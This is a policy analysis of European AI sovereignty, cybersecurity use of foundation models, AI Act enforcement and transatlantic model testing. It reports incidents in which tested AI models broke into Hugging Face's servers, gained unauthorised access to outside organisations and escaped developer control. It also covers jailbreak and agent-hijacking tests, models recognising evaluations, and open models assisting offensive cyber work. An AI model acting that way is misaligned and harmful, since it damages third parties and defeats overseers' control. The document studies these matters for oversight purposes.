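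Under one proposal for a model's constitution, citizens would suggest principles and a committee would decide on them, with a source for each principle and regular revisions. If people still disagreed after a full discussion, the constitution would include the minority's version beside the majority's. A Danish model might then explain both positions on a contested question, use the majority's by default, or leave the decision to a human.

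Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process with artificial citizens to see whether bad-faith participants could capture it. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith. This is mildly encouraging, though whoever appoints the committee would have a lot of power. The simulation didn't involve training a model, and they assume for now that developers can make a model follow the text. A model could also follow a Danish constitution in conversation and still help a persistent hacker, so national values and resistance to misuse need separate tests.

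### Where does the gap come from?

Money is one possible explanation. Stock told Nolan that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt computing cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Uplift studies need months of work and many participants, so a smaller company will probably run fewer of them. But a small budget doesn't explain the lack of a public framework, since writing one is cheap by comparison, METR's template is free, and Mistral raised €3 billion in September.

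Lower capability is a better reason for lighter testing, and the Code accepts it. A model that can't plan a biological attack doesn't need the same safeguards as one that can. But Mistral can't give this reason for cybersecurity, because it says the preview of Large 4 ranks among the world's top five models on an independent index.

Mistral can't watch for misuse of a model or withdraw it once the weights are public. But open release doesn't explain weak refusals, because developers who publish their weights still have considerable control over how a model behaves at release. By Mistral's own figures, one open-weight model refuses 51 percent of malicious cyber requests and another refuses 97 percent.

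Sovereignty affects safety practice more directly. Mistral argues that organisations should be able to do advanced security work "under their own policies", because a supplier's refusals can block legitimate research and losing access to a model during an attack is dangerous. A foreign supplier could use the same checks to stop a French ministry as to stop a criminal, so customers who want independence are asking Mistral to leave some of them out.

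An incident in July supports Mistral's argument. While OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. American labs' long safety documents evidently don't guarantee safe conduct, or safeguards that can tell defenders from attackers.

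American labs vet defenders and give them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This keeps the dangerous version away from most criminals, but defenders have to apply before an attack and could lose access if the company or the US government changes its mind. That can happen quickly, as European buyers saw in June.

Mistral could be more open about its own tests without reducing its customers' independence. It could publish what the October testers tried, which version they had, how often they succeeded and what Mistral fixed before releasing the weights. It would have to leave out the working attacks, but customers would know much better what they were installing.

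## Would domestic models make critical infrastructure safer?

A foundation model can help run a power grid, for example by reading sensor data and recommending which lines to relieve before they overheat. It can also search the grid's control software for flaws an attacker could exploit, and write repairs. Similarly, hospitals might use a model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and banks might use one to flag suspicious payments. Both could use another model to check the code behind these systems.

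AI that helps run a power grid has to be reliable and always available, so a less capable model on the operator's own machines may be a better choice than a more capable one hosted in another country. Capability matters more for finding security flaws, because the defender has to find them before an attacker does, and losing access to the model for a few hours usually does little harm.

### The AI Act and its unfinished standards

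The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component directly protects people or equipment. A system that disconnects an overloaded line would probably count, but one that forecasts next week's demand would not. For hospitals and banks, the Act lists specific high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients and scoring people's creditworthiness, but excludes detecting financial fraud.

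Recital 55 of the EU AI Act says that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components. A model that searches a grid's software for flaws is therefore not a safety component, even though a bad repair could shut down a substation. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model still has its own duties.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, and the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. An operator that downloads a model and builds the safety system itself becomes the provider. A grid operator that takes more control over a model therefore takes on more duties, whereas an army that does so tends to have fewer.

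Harmonised standards are supposed to explain what words like "appropriate" mean in practice. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. If the European Commission finds that a standard reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the Act.

The first AI Act standard to become applicable appears to be EN 18286, on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management covers how a company organises its compliance work, such as who approves a change to a system, but not how often the system may be wrong. The standard on risk management would be more useful to a grid operator, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*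 (2026) was still a draft when it went to national members for comment in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 JTC 21 standards in development and 18 published.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets the standards bodies work faster by skipping the final vote on a standard if members support the draft in the first round. They then hold comments from that round for the next version, so a standard may be published with a weakness that an engineer has already reported.

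### Cybersecurity law for operators and software makers

Three other EU laws apply whether or not the AI system is high-risk:

| Law | Who has duties | What they must do | Does the supplier's nationality matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 Directive | Operators in 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and water | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and report serious incidents | No, though foreign influence over a supplier can count as a risk |
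| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial companies | Test their defences and plan how to leave suppliers of critical services | Mostly no, but a non-EU supplier that regulators designate as critical needs an EU subsidiary |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Build products securely and repair flaws; fully applicable in December 2027 | No |

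Neither these laws nor the AI Act require a European model or set an easier test for one. A bank that uses AI for a critical function needs an exit plan whether the risk is an American export order or a French supplier's bankruptcy. Such plans would have been useful in June 2026.

A supplier's nationality may soon matter more. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity reform in the EU advances through Spain consultation* reports that the Commission has proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that covers supply-chain risks. The act would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a security concern. Chinese companies are the most likely targets, so an operator that plans to rely on a Chinese open-weight model should follow the proposal.

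### What the Commission has promised operators

The July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI deals with access to the best models, which these laws don't guarantee. Its most significant measure, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, is a European Blueprint for structured access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The European Commission and ENISA will write the blueprint as guidance for developers. It should set out which authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers qualify for access, how they must protect it, and how to process their requests quickly. Developers would also tell the EU early about planned access programmes.

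Developers don't have to follow any of this, but a clear procedure could still save time. When Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in June, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA therefore waited at least partly because Europe had to prepare. A hospital with a small IT department would probably need longer to prepare.

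The Blueprint should also include contingency measures for when a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access, but the plan doesn't specify them. The most useful would be a replacement model that operators had already installed and tested, since they can't do that properly in the days after a cut-off. The replacement would need European machines to run on. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla said of the plan, "Our dependency is not primarily about AI models," and pointed instead to the infrastructure behind them, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission wants to let operators run advanced models at its AI Factories, which are publicly funded computing centres, but this is the only one of the plan's nine key actions without a date.

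The Commission will also "explore" joint procurement, in which European organisations would buy access to a model together. As a group, they could negotiate lower prices or notice before a developer withdraws a model, but the developer would still have to obey orders from its own government.

Under the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are to build a secure testing platform for sectors such as energy, transport, health, finance and public administration. Operators could try models on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, without endangering real equipment. But they would have to arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so an operator without access to Mythos couldn't test it there. The platform's best use might be to run a foreign and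 a domestic model against the same simulated hospital and publish how many flaws each found. It won't check models for compliance with the AI Act, which a separate EU evaluation capacity is meant to support from 2027.

The Blueprint and the platform are both due by the end of 2026, but neither appears to have been published by early December. Because the Blueprint contains the contingency measures, operators still had no EU-level plan for a cut-off almost six months after the American order. Joint procurement has no deadline, but some smaller measures are in place. ENISA (2026) issued recommendations for defenders in July, and the EU's cybersecurity centre has opened a €96 million funding call. CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call* reports that €15 million of this is for AI tools for authorities, security teams, NIS2 operators and others.

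### When would a cut-off justify a weaker model?

Suppose, for illustration, that a grid operator's software has 50 serious flaws a year, and each one missed costs the operator €200,000 on average. If a foreign model finds 80 percent of the flaws and a domestic model finds 70 percent, the foreign model misses 10 and the domestic model misses 15. Missed flaws would then cost the operator €1 million more a year with the domestic model.

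The foreign model might also become unavailable. If a 30-day cut-off costs €3 million, the domestic model is the better choice only if the expected cost of cut-offs is more than €1 million a year. The yearly chance of a cut-off would therefore have to be greater than one third.

But the operator can also use the foreign model and keep the domestic one installed as a fallback. Suppose this costs €0.2 million a year and reduces the cost of a cut-off to €0.5 million. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each choice, compared with a foreign model that nobody ever cuts off:

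| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Foreign model only | Domestic model only | Foreign model with domestic fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | €150,000 | €1,000,000 | €225,000 |
| 20% | €600,000 | €1,000,000 | €300,000 |
| One third | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €367,000 |
| 50% | €1,500,000 | €1,000,000 | €450,000 |

With these numbers, the fallback is worth having once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 8 percent. It beats using only the domestic model even if a cut-off happens every year, because the operator keeps the better model for the other eleven months.

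But staff need to have already used the fallback on the operator's own software and know how many false alarms it raises. It also has to run somewhere the same order doesn't apply, so two models in one American company's cloud would be poor backups for each other.

The €3 million is the least certain number. In 30 days, only about four of the year's 50 flaws would appear, and the foreign model would have found about three of them. Missing those three would cost roughly €0.7 million. The rest would have to come from sources such as emergency contractors, delayed repairs, or attacks while the defenders are without their tools. An operator without these extra costs would need to expect about three cut-offs every two years for the domestic model to pay off.

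The June order also did less damage than assumed in the example. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. At €0.1 million a day, 19 days would cost €1.9 million, and the domestic model would be the better choice only if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above 53 percent. A six-month cut-off at the same daily cost would come to €18 million, and a yearly chance of about 6 percent would be enough. One cut-off in 2026 is too little evidence to estimate how likely the next one is or how long it would last.

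Going without a good model may also be getting riskier. ENISA now says that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). In July, the organisations ENISA consulted thought attackers would probably have working exploits before software makers released fixes.

A grid operator can't plan around a 30-day gap in access to the AI that helps run the grid, because losing the system for ten minutes during a storm could matter. The operator needs a model on its own machines and staff who can work without the model. A foreign model would also work if the operator held its weights, so the main remaining reasons to prefer a domestic developer are trust and the supply of later versions.

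### How far behind are the models Europe could control?

The example's ten-point gap is probably too small. Independent testers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, but the open-weight models they tested are Chinese. In mid-2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

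UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The testers also used a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a model released nearly seven months before it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

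A model that is only months behind can be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April, brought some of the largest jumps in ability UK AISI has seen. CAISI likewise concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both institutes tested models mainly as attackers, so their results are only a rough guide to how well a model finds and repairs flaws in an operator's own code.

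No comparable independent measurement seems to exist for a European model. Mistral Large 4 trails two Chinese models in cybersecurity even by Mistral's own figures, so its lag is probably longer than six months. Mistral has also been developing a model for banks that lack access to Mythos, as The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported in May, and has tested it with the French bank BNP Paribas. Nobody had independently demonstrated what it could do, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*.

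The result depends heavily on how many more flaws the foreign model finds. If the domestic model found 50 percent of the flaws, it would miss 15 more than the foreign one, at a cost of €3 million a year, and would break even only if a cut-off were certain every year. If it found 75 percent, the extra cost would be €0.5 million a year, and it would break even if the yearly chance of a cut-off were one in six.

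A weaker model can still be good enough when skilled people use it. According to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era*, ENISA thinks existing models can give results comparable to those of the newest ones when security experts work with them. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, describes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* how it built its own AI system for simulated attacks, and it urges others to adopt such tools responsibly. Defenders therefore have little reason to wait for Mythos before they start.

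The bottleneck may be repairing flaws rather than finding them. The Commission says that AI's ability to discover flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them. Heise online's *European answer to Mythos* quotes BNP Paribas's IT chief, Marc Camus: "The game changer is the speed at which we have to address vulnerabilities." If the grid operator's staff can repair only 30 flaws a year, a model that finds 40 is hardly more useful than one that finds 35, unless it also helps choose the most dangerous ones or writes better repairs. When repair is the bottleneck, the operator should spend its money on repairs before considering where its model comes from.

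The stronger objection to relying on a domestic model alone is that attackers can download open-weight models too. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

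UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair flaws before criminals get similar abilities without the safeguards. An operator that uses only Large 4 loses that time and may face criminals with a better model than its own. For now, the safest way for an operator to find flaws is therefore to use the best foreign model it can get and keep a domestic one ready to replace it.

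### What if every operator used the same European model?

A domestic model can also improve security while the foreign model is still available, by finding flaws that the foreign model missed. In the example, the foreign model misses 10 flaws a year. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the domestic model would find seven of those 10, saving €1.4 million. In practice, the two models would probably miss many of the same flaws, because models learn from much of the same public code. But finding only two of the 10 would still save €0.4 million, twice the cost of the fallback.

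Running a domestic model all year would cost more than keeping it in reserve. Staff time to check false alarms could easily cost more than the computing. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This benefit depends on the models being different, so it disappears if every operator replaces its foreign model with the same European one. Suppose 20 grid operators use the same control software and all check it with the domestic model. The same 15 flaws remain in all 20 networks, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it in every network. If some operators used a different model and shared what they found, they would all have fewer flaws left. Both the Blueprint and the testing platform are supposed to encourage this sharing.

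When many operators share a supplier, an attack on it can also harm all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. European ownership doesn't protect a supplier from mistakes or hackers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology site, Mistral confirmed in May that attackers had compromised its software development kit, the code customers use to connect their programs to its models, but denied that they had got into its infrastructure.

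Shared models carry a further risk when they help run infrastructure. Most of continental Europe's power grids are connected and synchronised. If neighbouring operators used the same model and it misread a drop in frequency, they might all disconnect customers at once and turn a small disturbance into a large one. Testing the model on each network separately might not reveal the problem, so operators would also need to simulate several networks together.

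DORA already requires banks to consider whether they depend too much on one supplier of critical services. NIS2 has no equally specific rule for hospitals or power companies. Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* lists banking, electricity and telecoms among the best-prepared critical sectors. Large companies in these sectors could probably run two models, but a small water utility would struggle to run even one. It would need a shared service, which should offer models from at least two developers.

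## Can Europe and the United States still test models together?

European and American officials still work together on how to test AI models, but they rarely test the same unreleased model or share results. Britain is the main exception. Its AI Security Institute has tested American models alongside its American counterpart, CAISI, since 2024, though for part of 2026 the White House barred British officials from testing the most advanced ones.

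Agreeing on methods takes much less trust than sharing results. Two institutes can agree on how many times to repeat a test question without revealing anything about a particular model. But if they share the results of an attack on a model's safeguards, each learns what the model can do and how to get past them.

### The International Network

The US government founded the International Network in November 2024 to bring together the public bodies that test AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has its own seat, while Germany and the other 25 EU countries take part only through the EU.

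In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US government had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the Commerce Department changed that institute's mission in June 2025 from advancing "the science of AI safety" to evaluating and enhancing American innovation. The Network now concentrates on how to measure what models can do. Britain coordinates it in 2026, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

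The new name makes little difference to testing whether a model can write malware, since an institute can run that test as either safety or security work. The new name may make tests for discrimination harder to agree on, because the US government has told its partner scientists to stop mentioning "AI fairness".

The US standards body NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI, which is part of NIST, participates in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. The Network based much of its guidance on a NIST draft, so Europeans benefit from American work on methods and would have to do more of it themselves if the United States left.

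### What the members have tested together

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts about a text it was given.

In February 2025, Singapore led an exercise on two more open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large. Members translated over 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, which matters in the EU because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Slovak. Members also found that an AI grader's ratings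 sometimes differed from those of human reviewers, so an institute that uses an AI grader has to check its ratings in every language.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills. Members used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of open-weight and closed models. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they did not rank the models.

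Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because the evaluator has to judge a series of actions. Suppose a tester asks an agent to empty a customer's account. If the agent tries but can't work the bank's software, a test that checks only the account balance would count it as safe, even though a more capable version would succeed. To tell whether an agent refused or failed, the evaluator has to read the record of its actions. Institutes also have to agree on settings, such as how many attempts an agent gets, before they can compare results.

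Nine of the ten members took part in the exercise on agents. The United States was not listed as a participant in that exercise or the February one. All three exercises used models that were already available. The Network has therefore let Europeans and Americans compare methods, but not examine a new American model together.

### What the 2026 guidance settles

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, run each question several times, check AI graders against human judgement, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs so that another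 institute can find out why it got a different result.

A clumsy prompt can make a model score below its real ability, so evaluators try several. One of the most useful rules in the guidance is that they should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

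Suppose a model would answer half of all questions correctly whichever prompt it gets. Testers in Paris try ten prompts on the same 100 questions and report the best score. Luck typically moves each score by about 5 points, and if it is independent from one prompt to the next, the best of the ten will average about 58 percent. Testers in Washington choose their prompt on 70 questions and report the score on the other 30. Their result will average 50 percent, but with only 30 questions, luck typically moves it by about 9 points. The two governments could argue about an 8-point difference that has nothing to do with the model. If both report scores on several hundred questions that they didn't use to choose the prompt, most of the difference disappears.

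The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies or how to interpret the results. France and the United States could agree that a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether anyone should release it. Shared methods can't settle that, because it depends on how much risk each government accepts.

The members also haven't decided whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that three national institutes have since published on such problems. Singapore's is about testing whole systems. France's advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and to know which decision their results will inform. Canada's recommends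 openness about a test's purpose and methods, but not about dangerous biological data or working jailbreaks. Deciding which foreign governments should get a jailbreak is harder than deciding to keep it from the public. The members plan to write about agents next.

### Three routes to an unreleased model

CAISI and UK AISI both depend on agreements with developers. The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Agreements with American labs that CAISI announced in May 2026 let it test models before release. Some developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI does some of this testing in classified settings because an evaluator may need secret knowledge to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is right.

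UK AISI has similar arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The following year they both examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers found two flaws that let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing can lead to quick fixes, at least when the fix is easy and the developer wants to make it.

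The AI Office instead has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, allows it to do so to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding access.

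*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the machines it runs on, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the officials ran and train the next version to pass them. The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline, and may request only what suits the purpose of the evaluation.

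Private evaluators have no such rights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often get limited access and little information or time. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to give them "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
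| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Access before release | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Depth of access | As agreed with the developer | As agreed with the developer | Up to everything the developer's staff can use |
| If the developer refuses | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Power to act on the results | None of its own | None | Can require fixes, or restrict or withdraw the model |
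| Known tests of American frontier models | Several, including GPT-5.6 | Several, including Mythos | None |

Of the three, the AI Office has by far the strongest formal powers, but it is the only one not known to have tested a frontier model. It was also the last to start, since its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

The American route is also not fully voluntary in practice. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June export order, so a developer that refuses a test must consider what the rest of the department might do.

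### How the AI Office has used its powers

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

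Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report an inquiry into specific companies. The inquiry covers July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a second testing incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name any companies.

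These requests were for documents, not for access to a model. By early December there was no public sign that the AI Office had demanded access under Article 92.

The inquiry has also exposed a possible gap in the law. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act's exclusion for research and pre-release testing covers the labs' tests. The Commission would have a stronger case if the tested models were versions of models already on sale, because developers have to manage the risks of those models throughout their lives. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can demand access to a model only around the time of its release, weeks or months after CAISI and UK AISI may have tested it. Europe would then depend on developers and foreign institutes for early warnings.

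The Commission can still act quickly once it suspects a breach. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only evidence that looks convincing at first sight, but it still has to obtain that evidence.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Those 40 people have to read every developer's safety reports and follow up on incidents as well as test models.

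### The long wait for Mythos

The EU tried to examine Mythos through ENISA and needed Anthropic's consent to do so. Anthropic promised access in June, but the American export order then cut ENISA off. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

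ENISA finally got access to Mythos 5 in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By then Anthropic had moved on to version 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

ENISA's use of Mythos also does not replace a regulator's test. ENISA wants to know how well the model finds flaws in European software, while the AI Office needs to know how well Anthropic's safeguards stop criminals from using it to find them. ENISA advises the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so some of what it learns may reach the regulator. But ENISA has Mythos because Anthropic agreed to provide it, and ENISA might wait even longer for the next version if it reported Anthropic to the regulator.

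### Has either institute tested a European model?

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published an evaluation of a European model. The closest is the February 2025 exercise, in which Britain and other Network members tested Mistral Large in ten languages. The exercise compared how models handle harmful requests but didn't measure whether Mistral's model could help with a serious cyberattack. One of the institutes could be among the unnamed "state authorities" that tested Mistral Large 4.

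This is mostly a matter of priorities. Both institutes examine the most capable models and have also tested Chinese open-weight models that come close. Mistral's models are further behind. But a ministry that puts Large 4 on its network needs to know about that model, and it can't learn much about it from results for Claude or GLM.

Anyone can download Large 4, so testers don't have to negotiate for access. UK AISI could run its existing cyber tests on the model and publish a direct comparison with the American and Chinese models. Access is a problem only for European models that developers don't publish, such as those Mistral tunes for the French armed forces. France would have to invite foreign testers to examine those, which it is unlikely to do for a model trained on its secrets.

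### Where sharing stops

Some American results never reach Europe because they are classified. If CAISI finds in classified testing that a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, it may be able to tell the AI Office only that a problem exists, and perhaps not even that. The AI Office could hardly base a legal decision on so little information. It would have to repeat the test, probably with experts from France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons.

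European law restricts sharing in the other direction, so CAISI couldn't get a developer's weights or source code from the AI Office just by asking. The AI Office can obtain them only because it promises to protect them. The experts it appoints must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission may disclose business secrets in its files only under strict conditions.

Joint testing is also harder because the AI Office is a regulator. UK AISI can tell a developer about a jailbreak and leave the developer to fix it. If the AI Office hears of the same jailbreak, it may ask whether the developer has broken the law, and it would find it hard to justify doing nothing about a serious one. The implementing regulation generally keeps authorities' confidential correspondence out of the file that an accused company can see, but it lets the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.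 A foreign institute that passes on a finding in confidence therefore can't be sure it will stay confidential. Developers may also be less frank with an institute that shares everything with the AI Office.

European testers have their own reason to be careful about sharing findings with Washington. If a European institute reported a jailbreak like the one that led to the June export order, the US might issue another order, which would cut off every European user from the model. Telling the developer first would probably be safer.

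Individual experts can get past some of these barriers more easily than governments can. The AI Act's Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including two Americans and two Britons. The Commission can appoint panel members, without an open call, to carry out an evaluation. An American expert could therefore test an American model for the EU, though confidentiality rules would prevent that expert from taking the results back to the United States.

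### The political obstacles

*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists three obstacles to closer cooperation: US policy is unpredictable, EU countries have no common position on China, and Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests. The paper is mainly about chips and was published in April, before the access restrictions.

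Events since then have confirmed two of the three. The June order treated allies like everyone else, and the temporary ban on British testers was just as hard to predict. An institute can't plan a months-long joint test if it doesn't know whether it will still have access to the model next week.

Calcara and Meyers also note that under the Biden administration's rules on AI chips, Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states faced stricter conditions than other EU countries. Washington could also treat EU countries differently on testing. If it gave early access only to the French institute, France would gain, but the AI Office would still have to negotiate for the other 26 countries.

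Other parts of the paper are out of date. It was written before the EU joined Pax Silica in June. Two of its remedies still apply, and either would have been useful in June: regular talks to avoid surprises, and joint planning for how each side would respond to a dangerous model.

They also recommend starting where interests already align, such as on older types of chips. For model testing, the best place to start is probably Chinese open-weight models. CAISI and UK AISI have each tested GLM-5.2, and the results reveal no Western company's secrets. European evaluators could download the same weights, split the work with them and check some of each other's results. EU governments disagree about China, but they can test a model together without agreeing on trade policy.

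The German Marshall Fund is more optimistic. It finds that both sides care about high-risk uses that affect national security, and advises Europeans to present joint work as addressing catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of "AI safety". The American government's behaviour in 2026 supports this. The government expanded CAISI's testing and reviewed GPT-5.6 before release, mostly out of concern about cyberattacks.

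But the more a government treats a test as a matter of national security, the more likely it is to classify the result. Europeans who adopt this language may therefore find it easier to start a joint project but harder to learn the results. They could reduce this problem by agreeing with the United States before each test which results both sides will get, such as the overall score and whether the developer fixed any flaws found.

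The German Marshall Fund also suggests working with American states. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office, and New York has a similar law. These offices resemble the AI Office more than CAISI does, because they too receive reports that companies are legally required to make. The state offices and the AI Office could compare what a developer told each of them about the same incident, as far as confidentiality rules allow. This option is uncertain too, because a December 2025 presidential order is intended to override state laws that conflict with federal AI policy.

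### Would a new European evaluator duplicate the work?

The Commission plans to fund an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that it should be running by 2027. According to the Commission's July action plan, it must cover cybersecurity and will also look at other risks, such as those from biotechnology. It will test how dangerous models are and how well their safeguards work, warn officials early about new risks, and support the AI Office. It won't certify that models comply with the AI Act.

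The plan offers developers "a European choice" of evaluator, so they can still hire someone else. If Anthropic asked the new body to repeat the cyber tests that UK AISI had just run, Europe would gain experienced staff but learn little about the model. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and the new body would hire some of them from institutes that already do this work.

Repeating some tests is valuable. In the example above, the testers in Paris got 58 percent only because they chose their prompt badly, and a second institute running the same test would reveal the mistake. Repeating a sample of the most important tests would be enough to catch such mistakes.

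The new body would add most where nobody else is testing. It could examine European models, which CAISI and UK AISI have mostly not tested, and check whether safeguards work in all 24 official EU languages. It could also keep a team ready to test a model within days if the AI Office demands access, because a legal right to a model's weights is of little use without experts to examine them.

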